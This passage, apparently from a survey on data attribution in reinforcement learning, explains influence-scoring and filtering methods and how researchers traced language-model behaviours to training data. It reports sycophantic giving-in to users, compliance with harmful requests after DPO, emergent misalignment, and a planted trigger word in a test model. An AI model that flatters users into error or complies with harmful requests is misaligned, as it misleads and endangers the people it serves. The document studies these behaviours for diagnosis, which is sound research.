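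The drop in roughness is weaker evidence than it looks. If a few records have very large scores, dividing every score by the largest leaves the others near zero, so roughness can be low without any grouping. The researchers also used the fully trained network to judge which situations were similar. The examples of car-following records are therefore important support for the second phase.

The phases affect which buffers are worth keeping for an investigator. Examining only the last round before an agent misbehaves may produce scores that are mostly noise, because the agent learned the behaviour much earlier. Buffers from the rounds in which the action's probability rose are more likely to contain an explanation.

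### Dropping the harmful records

If the scores identify harmful records, training without them should produce a better policy. Hu and colleagues first tested this on individual rounds. They deleted every record with a negative effect on the surrogate return, went back to the policy from the start of the round and trained it again on the remaining records. The return usually rose, whereas deleting a similar number of random records usually lowered it. In one Highway round, ordinary PPO had made the agent worse, and influence-based filtering did not help.

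They then filtered the data in every round, a method they call *iterative influence-based filtering*, or IIF. It calculates the scores using only the parameters at the start of the round, so it doesn't need an extra training run. Across six tasks, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match standard training. It also took 29% to 72% less time to reach standard PPO's best return. Dropping data at random did much worse than standard training, so IIF's benefit did not come simply from using less data.

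These savings may be somewhat optimistic, because Hu and colleagues tried several filtering levels and reported the best one for each task, with three runs per setting. In the most complex task, a walking robot, dropping only one in sixteen of the negative records worked best. In LunarLander, where a simulated craft has to land on a pad, dropping one in eight negative records reduced the number of rounds by 28% on average, but dropping all of them reduced it by only 9%. The researchers suspect this happens because the effects of records don't add up, so a record that looks harmful on its own may be useful once others are gone.

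They also applied IIF to GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to make its text less toxic. The model received the first 10 to 15 tokens of a passage and wrote 30 more, and a toxicity detector supplied the reward. IIF now treated each prompt and its whole response as one unit. The target function multiplied the log-probability of the response by the advantage at its last token, where the detector's reward arrives. With the earlier surrogate return, IIF improved faster than standard PPO at first but ended at about the same level.

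With the new target, IIF dropped about half the responses in each round, which cut the time per round from 88 seconds to 45. It matched standard training in about a third of the rounds and 17% of the time. It also reached a higher reward than standard training, in about a quarter of the time the full standard run took.

Hu and colleagues ran the final test with different prompts and a second detector to check that the model hadn't merely learned to score well on the first. IIF did better on this test too. However, the second detector was built for Danish and the test prompts are English Wikipedia comments, so its scores may not measure toxicity well. Rewards from the first detector also improved, but the model was trained on those rewards.

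### Following a record through later rounds

A score for one round can be misleading even if it is accurate for that round. Liu and colleagues removed individual records from LunarLander training and measured the effect after different numbers of rounds. Some records of actions that steadied the craft looked harmful at first but helped in the long run, while other records showed the reverse. Single-round scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode. Perhaps a good last-second manoeuvre helps immediately, while steadying the craft earlier helps only after the agent has learned to finish the landing.

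To estimate these longer effects without retraining, Liu and colleagues developed RL-IF. It follows how much the parameters would differ if one use of a record had been left out. Let Δ be that difference. Immediately after the omitted use, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla \ell(\theta,z)$$

where ℓ is the PPO loss, η is the learning rate and *b* is the number of records in the batch. This is the record's part of the step, in the opposite direction. Each later step *j* then changes the difference according to

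$$\Delta_j = (I-\eta H_j)\,\Delta_{j-1} + B_j\,\Delta_0$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, *H_j* is the average Hessian of the loss over the batch, and Δ₀ is the difference at the start of the current round, when the agent collected its data.

The first term is the *optimisation effect*, which is how later training changes the difference even if the data stay the same. In the trip-time example, the Hessian was 1 and the learning rate 0.1, so each new trip multiplied the effect of an old one by 0.9. TracIn leaves out this shrinking, but RL-IF includes it.

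The second term is the *sampling effect*, which comes from the change in later data. Its matrix is

$$B_j = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla\ell(\theta_{j-1},x)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(a_x\mid s_x)^{\top}$$

where θ₀ is the policy that collected the round's data and the sum covers the records *x* in the batch. The log-probability gradient measures how much more or less likely the changed agent would be to take each recorded action, and the loss gradient measures what training on that record does. This avoids the problem of differentiating a random draw, because the probability of an action has a gradient even though the draw doesn't. For the rest of the round that contains the omitted record, *B_j* is zero, since the agent has already collected that data.

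Suppose a policy has one parameter, and leaving out a record makes it 0.100 lower at the start of the next round. If ηH is 0.2 and *B* is 0.05, the difference after one step is 0.8 × (−0.100) + 0.05 × (−0.100) = −0.085. After a second step, it is 0.8 × (−0.085) + 0.05 × (−0.100) = −0.073. Without the sampling term, the difference after two steps would be −0.064.

RL-IF multiplies the final difference by the gradient of the target:

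$$\text{score}(z) = -\nabla f(\theta_T)\cdot\Delta_T$$

The minus sign is there because Δ describes the record's *removal*. If the gradient in the example is 3, the score is about +0.22, so the record raised the target. Liu and colleagues again use the surrogate return, but calculate it with data from the policy at the end of the period.

Repeating the recursion for every record would take too long, so the method starts from the gradient of the target and works backwards through training once. This gives a vector at each earlier step, and multiplying that vector by the gradient of any record in the step's batch gives the record's score.

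### How accurate are the longer scores?

Liu and colleagues tested RL-IF with the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method ranks the results of retraining. They trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, with PPO for two consecutive rounds, removed random sets of records and let each retrained agent collect new data.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
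| Random scores | −0.03 ± 0.06 | −0.06 ± 0.03 |
| TracIn | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| RL-IF, optimisation term only | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| RL-IF, both terms | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |

RL-IF scored higher than TracIn on both robots, but its scores are modest. If the results follow a roughly normal distribution, a score of 0.22 means RL-IF puts two randomly chosen sets in the right order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Random variation between training runs lowers these scores, so even a perfect method would score below 1. Still, a developer could not rely on RL-IF alone to decide which batch of data made Ant misbehave.

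The test also removed very large sets of 4,096 records each, which is a whole round's data under the settings that Liu and colleagues list for these robots. Removing half the data from two rounds is a much larger change than the recursion assumes. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but they trained both robots with Adam in their main experiments.

RL-IF was more accurate in tests that removed individual records and kept the later data fixed. In these tests, its scores correlated strongly with the results of retraining, and the correlation fell only slowly as the period grew from one round to five. TracIn did well for one round but not for longer periods. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, also reports a strong correlation when the later data is fixed. These results support the optimisation term, but they measure the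 fixed-future counterfactual, so they can't show whether RL-IF predicts what a changed agent would do with its own new data.

### Filtering several rounds at once

Liu and colleagues used RL-IF to build a filtering method called RINSE. It runs PPO normally for up to five rounds, stopping earlier if the return falls. It then scores all the records from those rounds and removes some of the most harmful ones. Finally, it returns to the starting policy and retrains on the remaining records, without collecting new data, before moving on to the next group of rounds.

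The table compares RINSE with IIF. Data and time are percentages of what standard PPO needed to reach the same returns, averaged over three return levels near PPO's peak, so lower is better.

| Task | Data: IIF | Data: RINSE | Time: IIF | Time: RINSE | Best return: PPO | Best return: IIF | Best return: RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86% | 75% | 110% | 103% | 734 | 862 | 1,643 |
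| HalfCheetah | 58% | 45% | 75% | 64% | 1,317 | 1,438 | 1,470 |
| LunarLander | 53% | 50% | 76% | 90% | 99 | 195 | 195 |
| BipedalWalker | 75% | 47% | 95% | 68% | 48 | 111 | 146 |
| Hopper | 72% | 64% | 95% | 89% | 365 | 404 | 431 |
| FrozenLake | 64% | 54% | 133% | 116% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

RINSE needed the least data in every task, though in LunarLander its advantage over IIF was small. It was slower than standard PPO on Ant and FrozenLake because the scoring and second round of training took 62% to 128% as long as ordinary training. The large improvement in Ant's return is uncertain because the standard error was 409 over three runs.

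Following records for longer seemed to help. On Ant and HalfCheetah, results improved as the number of rounds rose from one to about five, but not beyond that. Without the rule for stopping early, the agent learned slowly and erratically on Ant and BipedalWalker, perhaps because RINSE sometimes evaluated records using a policy that had just become worse. Dropping more records was risky. On HalfCheetah, removing half or all of the records with negative scores led to a lower final return than standard PPO.

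Liu and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment with GPT-Neo, updating only a small set of added parameters. RINSE reached standard PPO's best toxicity level more than three times as fast as PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF. They used a detector from the same Danish toolkit, so the earlier doubt also applies here. They also checked whether the model had reduced toxicity by writing worse text. At the same toxicity level, its responses were at least as fluent as the standard model's and more varied.

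These filtering results show that the scores are useful on average, but not that each one is right. If 60% of the records a method removes are harmful and the rest are as helpful as those are harmful, removing them all may still improve training. But an investigator using the scores to explain one action could easily pick one of the helpful records.

### How much does the change in later data matter?

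On Ant and HalfCheetah, the sampling term made almost no difference to RL-IF's accuracy, so Liu and colleagues left it out of RINSE. But Rege proves that ignoring the change in later data can reverse the sign of a record's effect. The two results are compatible because they concern updates of very different sizes.

In the charger example, the signs disagreed at a learning rate of 2 but agreed at 0.1. The reversal took two trips, so the short test on Ant and HalfCheetah could have produced one. The much smaller updates in that test better explain why the sampling term mattered so little. But the test's length limits the conclusion, since a record in the first round could change only one later round of data, and a record in the second round could change none.

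Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the sampling effect over many rounds, but they assume that the learning rate shrinks as training continues. Specifically, it is inversely proportional to the number of rounds since the record. After *H* rounds, the sampling effect is then at most

$$e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha}-1$$

times a bound on the optimisation effect. The number α grows with the learning rate, the size of the gradients and the sensitivity of the action probabilities. If α is 0.1, the limit is 30% after five rounds and 75% after a hundred. If α is 1, the limit after five rounds is more than twelve times the bound, so it no longer shows that the sampling effect is small.

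The limit depends heavily on the assumption that steps shrink. If the sampling effect could add 10% in every round, as it might with a constant learning rate, the general form of their limit would be 1.1^*H* − 1 after *H* rounds. That is about 0.61 after five rounds and over 13,000 after a hundred. The true effect may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't rule out a large one.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a change of sign for individual records, because it compares the sampling effect with the largest optimisation effect that training could produce, not with each record's own effect. In the charger example, the fixed-future effect was only −0.004 because opposite effects nearly cancelled, so even a small sampling effect could have reversed its sign.

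Results on FrozenLake suggest that the sampling term can matter in practice. Liu and colleagues removed records, let the agent collect new data and compared the results with three estimates. The correlation was 0.69 with both terms, 0.46 with the optimisation term alone and 0.54 for TracIn. The standard errors of the last two were about 0.16, so the gap in correlation could be due to chance. But it fits the theory, because the learning rate was 50 times higher than for Ant and HalfCheetah and the loss was much less curved, so later training did less to shrink the difference between the two agents.

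The experiments on Ant and HalfCheetah don't directly measure the sampling effect either. RL-IF's sampling term accounts for changes in how likely the agent is to take an action in a recorded state, but not for changes in which states it reaches. If the delivery robot makes a different first turn, it reaches a different second junction, which may matter more than a slightly different choice at a junction it has already seen. RL-IF's accuracy scores are only about 0.2, so it could be missing a large effect from changes in the states reached.

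Rege offers a way to decide how far to follow the later data. Suppose an investigator lets the later data change in response to a record's removal for a few rounds, then treats further data as unaffected. Her error is the sum of what she misses in each later round. Each amount depends on how much of the parameter change remains, how strongly it affects the data, and how much the final result would vary across the possible data. With good bounds on these three quantities, she could choose the shortest period that keeps the error acceptable, but such bounds are hard to obtain for a neural network.

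A researcher could also measure the effect of removing certain records by retraining the agent twice without them, once on the original later data and once on newly collected data. Repeating both versions with several random seeds would show how much of the difference comes from the agent's changed experience.

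## Can a language model's behaviour be traced to its reinforcement learning?

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked its answers for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company later traced the habit to a reward used in the model's reinforcement learning.

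### From a word to a reward

The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis linked it to Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model. Nerdy came with a prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the others.

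The prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected the training because goblins had become more common from one model to the next. It used Codex, its programming agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

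The reward may have favoured playful answers, which happened to mention goblins more often, rather than the word itself. The effect on training could be the same, because a method such as GRPO reinforces every token in a high-scoring answer. The preference could also have been tiny. Suppose a model gives eight equally good answers, and the two that mention goblins score 0.1 higher. GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so these two get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if the gap had been 10. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the preference or name its algorithm.

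The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. The company concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. This is plausible, but anything else in training that encouraged creature words with or without the prompt could have produced the same result.

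The habit could also reach later models through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, because developers sometimes reuse a model's outputs as examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

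None of these steps measured how much an individual sample influenced the model. The reward audit compared groups of outputs, and the search found examples by their wording, regardless of their effect. OpenAI also reports no controlled retraining. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell, but the retirement only stopped people from using the prompt. OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training.

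The account is convincing because several separate comparisons point to the same reward, but they are all correlations. To test whether the reward caused the behaviour, OpenAI would have to train a model without the reward and let that model produce its own fine-tuning examples. If OpenAI reused the old examples, the new model could learn to mention goblins from them.

### A test with a planted cause

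Attribution methods are easier to check when the investigator already knows the cause. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) therefore planted a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT".

A model would almost never write QZXBT by chance, so it first had 200 steps of supervised training on ten examples. It then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, making four attempts at each of four prompts per step. In the first 200 of those steps, a random half of the attempts could receive an 8-point bonus for containing QZXBT. The attempts that received this bonus are the planted cause that a good method should find.

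Nautiyal calls the test suite BehaviorTrace. Three training runs with the same settings but different random seeds produced models that wrote QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of twenty test prompts.

Nautiyal tested whether the bonus rollouts caused the behaviour by retraining without them. This test used an earlier, similar set of runs, in which the bonus was available throughout. The share of test prompts on which the model wrote QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random changed nothing. This is good evidence that the bonus mattered, but the smallest drop is only three answers out of twenty. In the run with the largest drop, the model still wrote QZXBT about 65% of the time, because supervised training had already taught it much of the habit.

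### What the scores were detecting

Nautiyal first scored whole training steps. The targeted methods, including versions of TracIn and TRAK, compared each step's gradient with the gradient for producing QZXBT. As a control, Nautiyal also ranked the steps by gradient size alone, without using information about the behaviour.

About 1,500 of the 16,000 rollouts had received the bonus. Each method selected that many rollouts, and the table shows how many of its selections had received the bonus.

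| How the rollouts were chosen | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best targeted method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance, all steps | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Chance, early steps with a nonzero gradient | 47.2% | 46.8% | 43.2% |

The targeted methods scored well above the 9% chance rate, but so did gradient size alone. It reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and matched or beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds. Picking rollouts at random from the early steps would have done better than any of these methods.

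Gradient size can identify the steps where the bonus mattered because GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage relative to the others in its group. Suppose all four attempts at a prompt contain QZXBT and earn the same ordinary reward. Without the bonus, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. If two attempts receive the bonus, their advantage is +1 and the other two get −1. The bonus therefore creates gradients where there would have been none, and a method can find those steps without detecting anything about QZXBT.

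This example also suggests that many of the bonus rollouts, which are the planted cause, may have taught the model very little, even though removing all of them had a clear effect. The two attempts without the bonus also contain QZXBT, so they lower the word's probability about as much as the other two raise it. The model learns to write QZXBT mainly from groups where some attempts lack it. At step 100, between 82% and 93% of responses already contained the word, and at 90%, about two-thirds of the groups would have it in all four attempts.

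Scoring whole steps also cannot separate the bonus rollouts from the others in the same step, because all sixteen rollouts in a step share one gradient. Among the early steps, every method was within about three percentage points of chance.

In an earlier version of the test, Nautiyal kept only the first 65,536 numbers of each gradient to save space. Those numbers covered about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary, and QZXBT wasn't among them, so the scores contained no information about it. The final version compresses the whole gradient instead.

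### Single rollouts and single words

Nautiyal next calculated a separate gradient for each rollout. The training logs hadn't kept the rollouts' text, so this test used new rollouts from the model at step 100. It measured how often a method ranked a rollout with QZXBT above one without it for the same prompt. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Because the model was never trained on these rollouts, the test measures whether the scores can be used to identify the behaviour, which is easier than finding its cause.

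On seed 2, the score based on the gradient's direction got 67% of these comparisons right, and gradient size got 72%. But *fluency*, the average log-probability the model gives to the words of a response, also got 72%, and it did at least as well as the gradient scores on the other seeds. By step 100 the model nearly always wrote QZXBT, so a response without it had a low probability. Any score that depends on probability will therefore seem to detect the word.

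Nautiyal then adjusted the scores for fluency:

| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 49% | 62% | 63% |
| Gradient size | 73% | 52% | 74% |

Direction fails on the first seed and size fails on the second. When Nautiyal generated a fresh set of attempts from the same seed 1 model, the result for direction dropped from 62% to 53%, which is too close to chance to count as a success. A researcher who ran the test only once could have reported either result in good faith. The confidence intervals didn't account for this because they measured only the variation within one set of attempts, not the variation between sets or between training runs.

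One signal did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the direction of the gradient for the QZXBT tokens alone with a target built from places where the word occurs in real responses. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. A target that placed QZXBT artificially at the start of a reply gave −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The word usually appears in the middle of a sentence, so the artificial target did not match its usual position. The few QZXBT tokens also contribute only a small part of the gradient for a whole response, which may be why the scores for whole rollouts were so unstable.

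This result is promising, but some agreement is expected when both gradients are for the same word. An investigator who knows the word could also just search for it. Nautiyal leaves open whether the approach would work for a behaviour that spans a whole response, such as flattery.

BehaviorTrace is a preprint by one independent researcher that uses one small model, one algorithm and one planted word. The tests on single rollouts used only one attribution method at one point in training. RL-IF was not among the methods tested, and the stand-in for the approach of Hu and colleagues covered only late rollouts, so it could not have found an early cause. The study can't establish that attribution fails on larger models. However, ranking by gradient size or fluency takes little compute, and a method that can't outperform those rankings hasn't been shown to find causes.

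### Tracing a behaviour to preference data

Causes are easier to test in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers often use DPO instead of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or before another round of reinforcement learning. The dataset is fixed, so an investigator can remove some pairs and retrain.

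Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published training data. Before DPO, the model almost always refused harmful requests. After DPO, it sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 prompts of this kind, 7.63% of its responses were harmful.

Their method uses *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They gave the model from before DPO a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtracted the average activation for the refusal from that for the harmful answer. Averaging this difference over 150 prompts gave a direction *v* that represents the change in behaviour. For a training pair *d* with prompt *p*, chosen response *r*⁺ and rejected response *r*⁻, the score is

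$$\mathrm{score}(d) = \cos\big(v,\ \bar a(p,r^+) - \bar a(p,r^-)\big)$$

where *ā* is the average activation over the response. A pair scores highly if the difference between its two responses points in the same direction as the change in behaviour.

Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model after either removing the highest-scoring pairs or swapping the chosen and rejected responses in them. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after each change to the 378,341 pairs.

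| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| A language model's toxicity ratings | 3.48% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Activations | 5.13% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

This tests a cause directly, at least for a large group of pairs. Many of the top pairs were mislabelled, with a harmful answer marked as chosen and a refusal as rejected. Swapping those labels worked best, but it also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to 68.2%. Swapping the labels on random pairs helped too, so not all of the improvement came from finding the right ones.

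Activations did worse than the other two methods when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. The published margins of error account for the choice of test prompts but not differences between training runs, so the smaller gaps in the table may not be reliable.

The researchers hadn't known about this behaviour in advance. They found it by comparing changes in the model's answers to ordinary user prompts against a sample of training pairs, then grouping similar cases. A person still had to read the groups and notice which one was dangerous.

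### When every pair looks harmless

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case where the pairs behind a behaviour were not visibly wrong, unlike those behind OLMo 2's harmful answers. They asked OLMo 3 7B questions that it answered correctly, then told it in various ways that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after. The reinforcement learning that followed left this rate about the same, so an investigator who examined only that stage would have missed the source of the increase.

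The preference data contained almost nothing that resembled the behaviour. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. A text search found eleven examples in which a user corrected a fact, and the model didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. A language model that judged all the pairs found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones, so the data didn't reward agreement in general either.

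The difference came from which models had written the responses. In about half of the data, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. OLMo gave in 35% of the time when Blank and colleagues trained it on this half alone, and 0.6% of the time when they reversed the two models' roles.

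The reversal is strong evidence of a dataset-level cause. It doesn't show that the source models' tendency to give in is that cause, because the two models also differ in size and ability. Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo with different pairs of source models and found that the ratio between the paired models' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in OLMo's rate. But larger models often give in more, so ability could still account for part of this relationship.

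The developers then tried the activation method of Xiao and Aranguri on the same data. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs barely reduced the behaviour. The method may have failed, but other results suggest that there was no small group of bad pairs to find. A second method selected the 25,000 pairs that should encourage the behaviour most, but these had little or no more effect than 25,000 random pairs. About 75,000 random pairs from the half with the two Qwen models, less than 30% of the whole dataset, were enough to produce the full effect.

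Leave-one-out scores would be close to zero for every pair here, as they were for the three slips in the corridor. The useful question is about the choice of source models, and ranking individual pairs would not answer it.

### From a feature to web documents

Some researchers look for the origin of a behaviour in the text a model was trained on before reinforcement learning or any other fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made the models misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to see which features had become stronger. These included sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions.

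They tested the features by changing them directly. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after the harmful fine-tuning. Random features had almost no such effect in the models where they were tested. This shows that some features can cause the behaviour, but it doesn't show where those features came from.

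To look for a source, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features. The top documents included descriptions of villains and stories of domination. When the researchers fine-tuned models on cleaned-up versions of 1,000 such documents, at most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. They also had another language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, with less than 10% incoherent. When the questions and answers were inspired by random documents instead, about 4% were misaligned.

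The content of the documents therefore had some effect once a model had rewritten it. The researchers acknowledge that the link between the original documents and the features is only a correlation. The models' own training data isn't public, so nobody knows whether any of the models was trained on these documents.

### Choosing data for reinforcement learning

Developers can also use influence scores to choose training data without trying to explain a particular behaviour, as in the detoxification experiments described earlier. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, define a sample's influence as the effect of its removal on the final training reward. They estimate this by comparing the sample's gradient with the average gradient of all the samples, and report that the scores help models reach higher rewards faster. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues,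 in *Data Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, use influence functions to choose data for training with automatically checkable rewards. They do this without generating new attempts for each estimate.

A method that measures a sample's usefulness by the training reward can't reveal that the reward is wrong. In OpenAI's Nerdy training, it would probably have rated as helpful the samples that taught the model to mention goblins.

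Shu and colleagues rely less on the reward, since their filter uses human-preferred solutions as its reference. It drops rollouts that push the model in the opposite direction to those solutions and gives more weight to rollouts that agree with them most strongly. On five models with one to eight billion parameters, the method significantly improved results in 36 of 45 comparisons. The smallest model answered 46.1% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, up from 40.3% with standard PPO. Dropping half of the rollouts at random gave worse results than using the agreement scores.

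Among rollouts that reached the right answer, GPT-4o more often labelled those with negative scores as containing nonsense, missing steps or faulty logic. Its labels matched human ones in 93 of 100 cases. This is a correlation between the scores and bad reasoning. The training experiments do test causation, but they measure how the whole filter affects accuracy and don't trace any particular habit to a rollout. Standard PPO also didn't have the reference solutions to guide its updates, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information.

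## When does attribution expose biased data, and when does it miss it?

Influence scores relate training samples to the policy. Bias is a difference between the training data and the situations the agent will meet in use, so the scores can reveal bias only if their target function contains information about that difference. An investigator therefore needs evidence from outside the dataset to call it biased.

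### From a list of samples to a biased dataset

Suppose a self-driving car brakes on clear roads. The investigator needs a target function, so she starts from this behaviour and chooses, for example, the log-probability of braking in one of those situations. She then ranks the training records by their influence on it and looks for something the top records have in common.

A pattern means little until the investigator compares it with the rest of the log. If 90 of the top 100 records show wet roads, that is striking when only 10% of the log does, but it is what chance would produce when 90% does. Even a striking pattern is only a hypothesis. To test it, she changes the wet-road records, retrains the car and checks whether it still brakes. For comparison, she also retrains it after changing an equal number of other records.

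If the agent stops braking only when the wet-road records are changed, those records helped to cause the braking, but they may still describe the roads accurately. To show that they are biased, an investigator also has to know, for example, that wet roads are less common where the agent is used than in the records, or that the simulator gave the tyres the wrong grip. Koh and Liang could call their hospital records biased because they had deleted twenty children's records themselves.

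### A cue that usually comes with the cause

In this constructed example, a car might learn to brake for a traffic cone (the cue) instead of a worker (the cause), because cones usually stand where people are working. The input is *x* = (cue, cause), where each entry is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The policy brakes with probability σ(θ·*x*), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1+*e*^−*u*) is the sigmoid function. It starts with θ = (0, 0), so it brakes half the time whatever is present.

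The car has 100 records of braking. In 98 of them, a cone and a worker appear together and braking has an advantage of +1. In the other two, the cone stands alone and braking has an advantage of −1. The investigator wants to know why the trained car brakes at a lone cone, *x*_new = (1, 0).

At θ = 0, the gradient of the log-probability of braking is *x*/2. Leaving out the learning rate, the TracIn score of record *i* is

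$$\mathrm{score}(i) = A_i\,\frac{x_i}{2}\cdot\frac{x_{\text{new}}}{2}$$

Each record with a worker scores (½, ½)·(½, 0) = +0.25, and each lone-cone record scores −0.25. The totals are +24.5 for the worker records and −0.5 for the lone-cone records. One update on the average of all the records, with a learning rate of 1, raises the probability of braking at a lone cone from 50% to 62%, even though both lone-cone records push that probability down.

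No single record looks odd. Every advantage is correct, every score has the same size, and 98 records tie for first place. The problem appears only when the investigator adds up the scores separately for records with and without a worker. Nearly all the push towards braking when nobody is there came from records where a worker was present. She has to think of that grouping herself, and a different one, such as time of day, might show nothing. Koh and colleagues found that on real data, such sums are only rough estimates.

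Whether this dataset is biased depends on how often cones stand alone on real roads, but the attribution scores are the same regardless. If half of all cones in use stand alone, the log is badly unrepresentative. If only 2% do, the log is accurate and the car has not learned enough from its rare cases.

The scores also depend on when the investigator calculates them. Suppose the car later brakes 99.9% of the time for a cone with a worker and 90% of the time for a lone cone, and the advantages haven't changed. Each record with a worker now scores 0.001 × 0.1 = +0.0001, while each lone-cone record scores −0.01. The totals are +0.0098 and −0.02. With only the last checkpoint, an investigator would find that the data discourage braking at lone cones, which is true at that stage but doesn't explain how the habit began.

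### Cases that nobody recorded

Attribution can only score records that are in the log. If the log had no lone cones at all, the other 98 records would keep their scores of +0.25, and there would be no group to compare them with.

CoinRun is a case of this kind. If an investigator asked why the agent ran past a coin that had moved, the most influential training records would probably show it running right, collecting a coin and receiving the correct reward. She might notice that the coin was always at the end of the level. But the agent also always started on the left, and influence scores don't show which of these shared features affected its behavior. In the version with 2% of coins placed randomly, she could compare records from those levels with the rest.

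Attribution has the same difficulty when an offline agent overestimates an action missing from its log. The delivery robot's estimate for the right turn was wrong because of how its network generalised from other records. Attribution would give those records the high scores, even though they may all be accurate.

### Errors that every record shares

If a simulator gives wet floors too much grip, every wet-floor record contains the same error. Attribution can miss this error because no record stands out in the ranking. The effect of the preference data that made OLMo 3 give in to users was also spread across many examples.

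Grouping attribution scores by source helps expose bias if the data came from more than one source. Suppose a robot was trained on 9,000 simulated records and 1,000 from a real floor, and an investigator attributes its log-probability of driving fast on water to those records. If the scores sum to +30 for the simulated records and −5 for the real ones, the simulated records made driving fast more likely and the real ones made it less likely, so she has a reason to measure the real floor's grip when wet. If all the records had come from one simulator, she would have no second source to compare, however she sorted them.

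### A target from the same faulty simulator

The most misleading scores come from a target function that contains the error. In the earlier example of the car whose simulated drivers always give way, cutting in is worth 1 in the simulator and −1.02 on a real road. If waiting is worth 0 in both and the policy chooses each action half the time, then in the simulator cutting in has an advantage of +0.5 and waiting has −0.5.

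A record of cutting in makes cutting in more likely, and so does a record of waiting, because its advantage is negative. If the investigator uses the surrogate return from the same buffer, both kinds of record push in the direction of the average gradient and count as helpful, so a filter such as IIF would keep them all. With the real values, the advantages would be −0.51 for cutting in and +0.51 for waiting, the target's gradient would point the other way, and every record would count as harmful.

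Using the log-probability of cutting in as the target avoids this mistake. It identifies the records that taught the car to cut in, but the investigator needs outcomes from real roads to show that cutting in is wrong.

### Scoring robot demonstrations

Several robotics studies use such outcomes or a small set of trusted demonstrations. The robots in these studies learn by imitation from a fixed dataset, which makes influence much easier to estimate than with PPO.

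Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, first train a policy on human demonstrations and then let the robot attempt the task. Each attempt τ_j has a return *R* of 1 for success or −1 for failure. With *m* attempts of length *H*, the score of a demonstration ξ is

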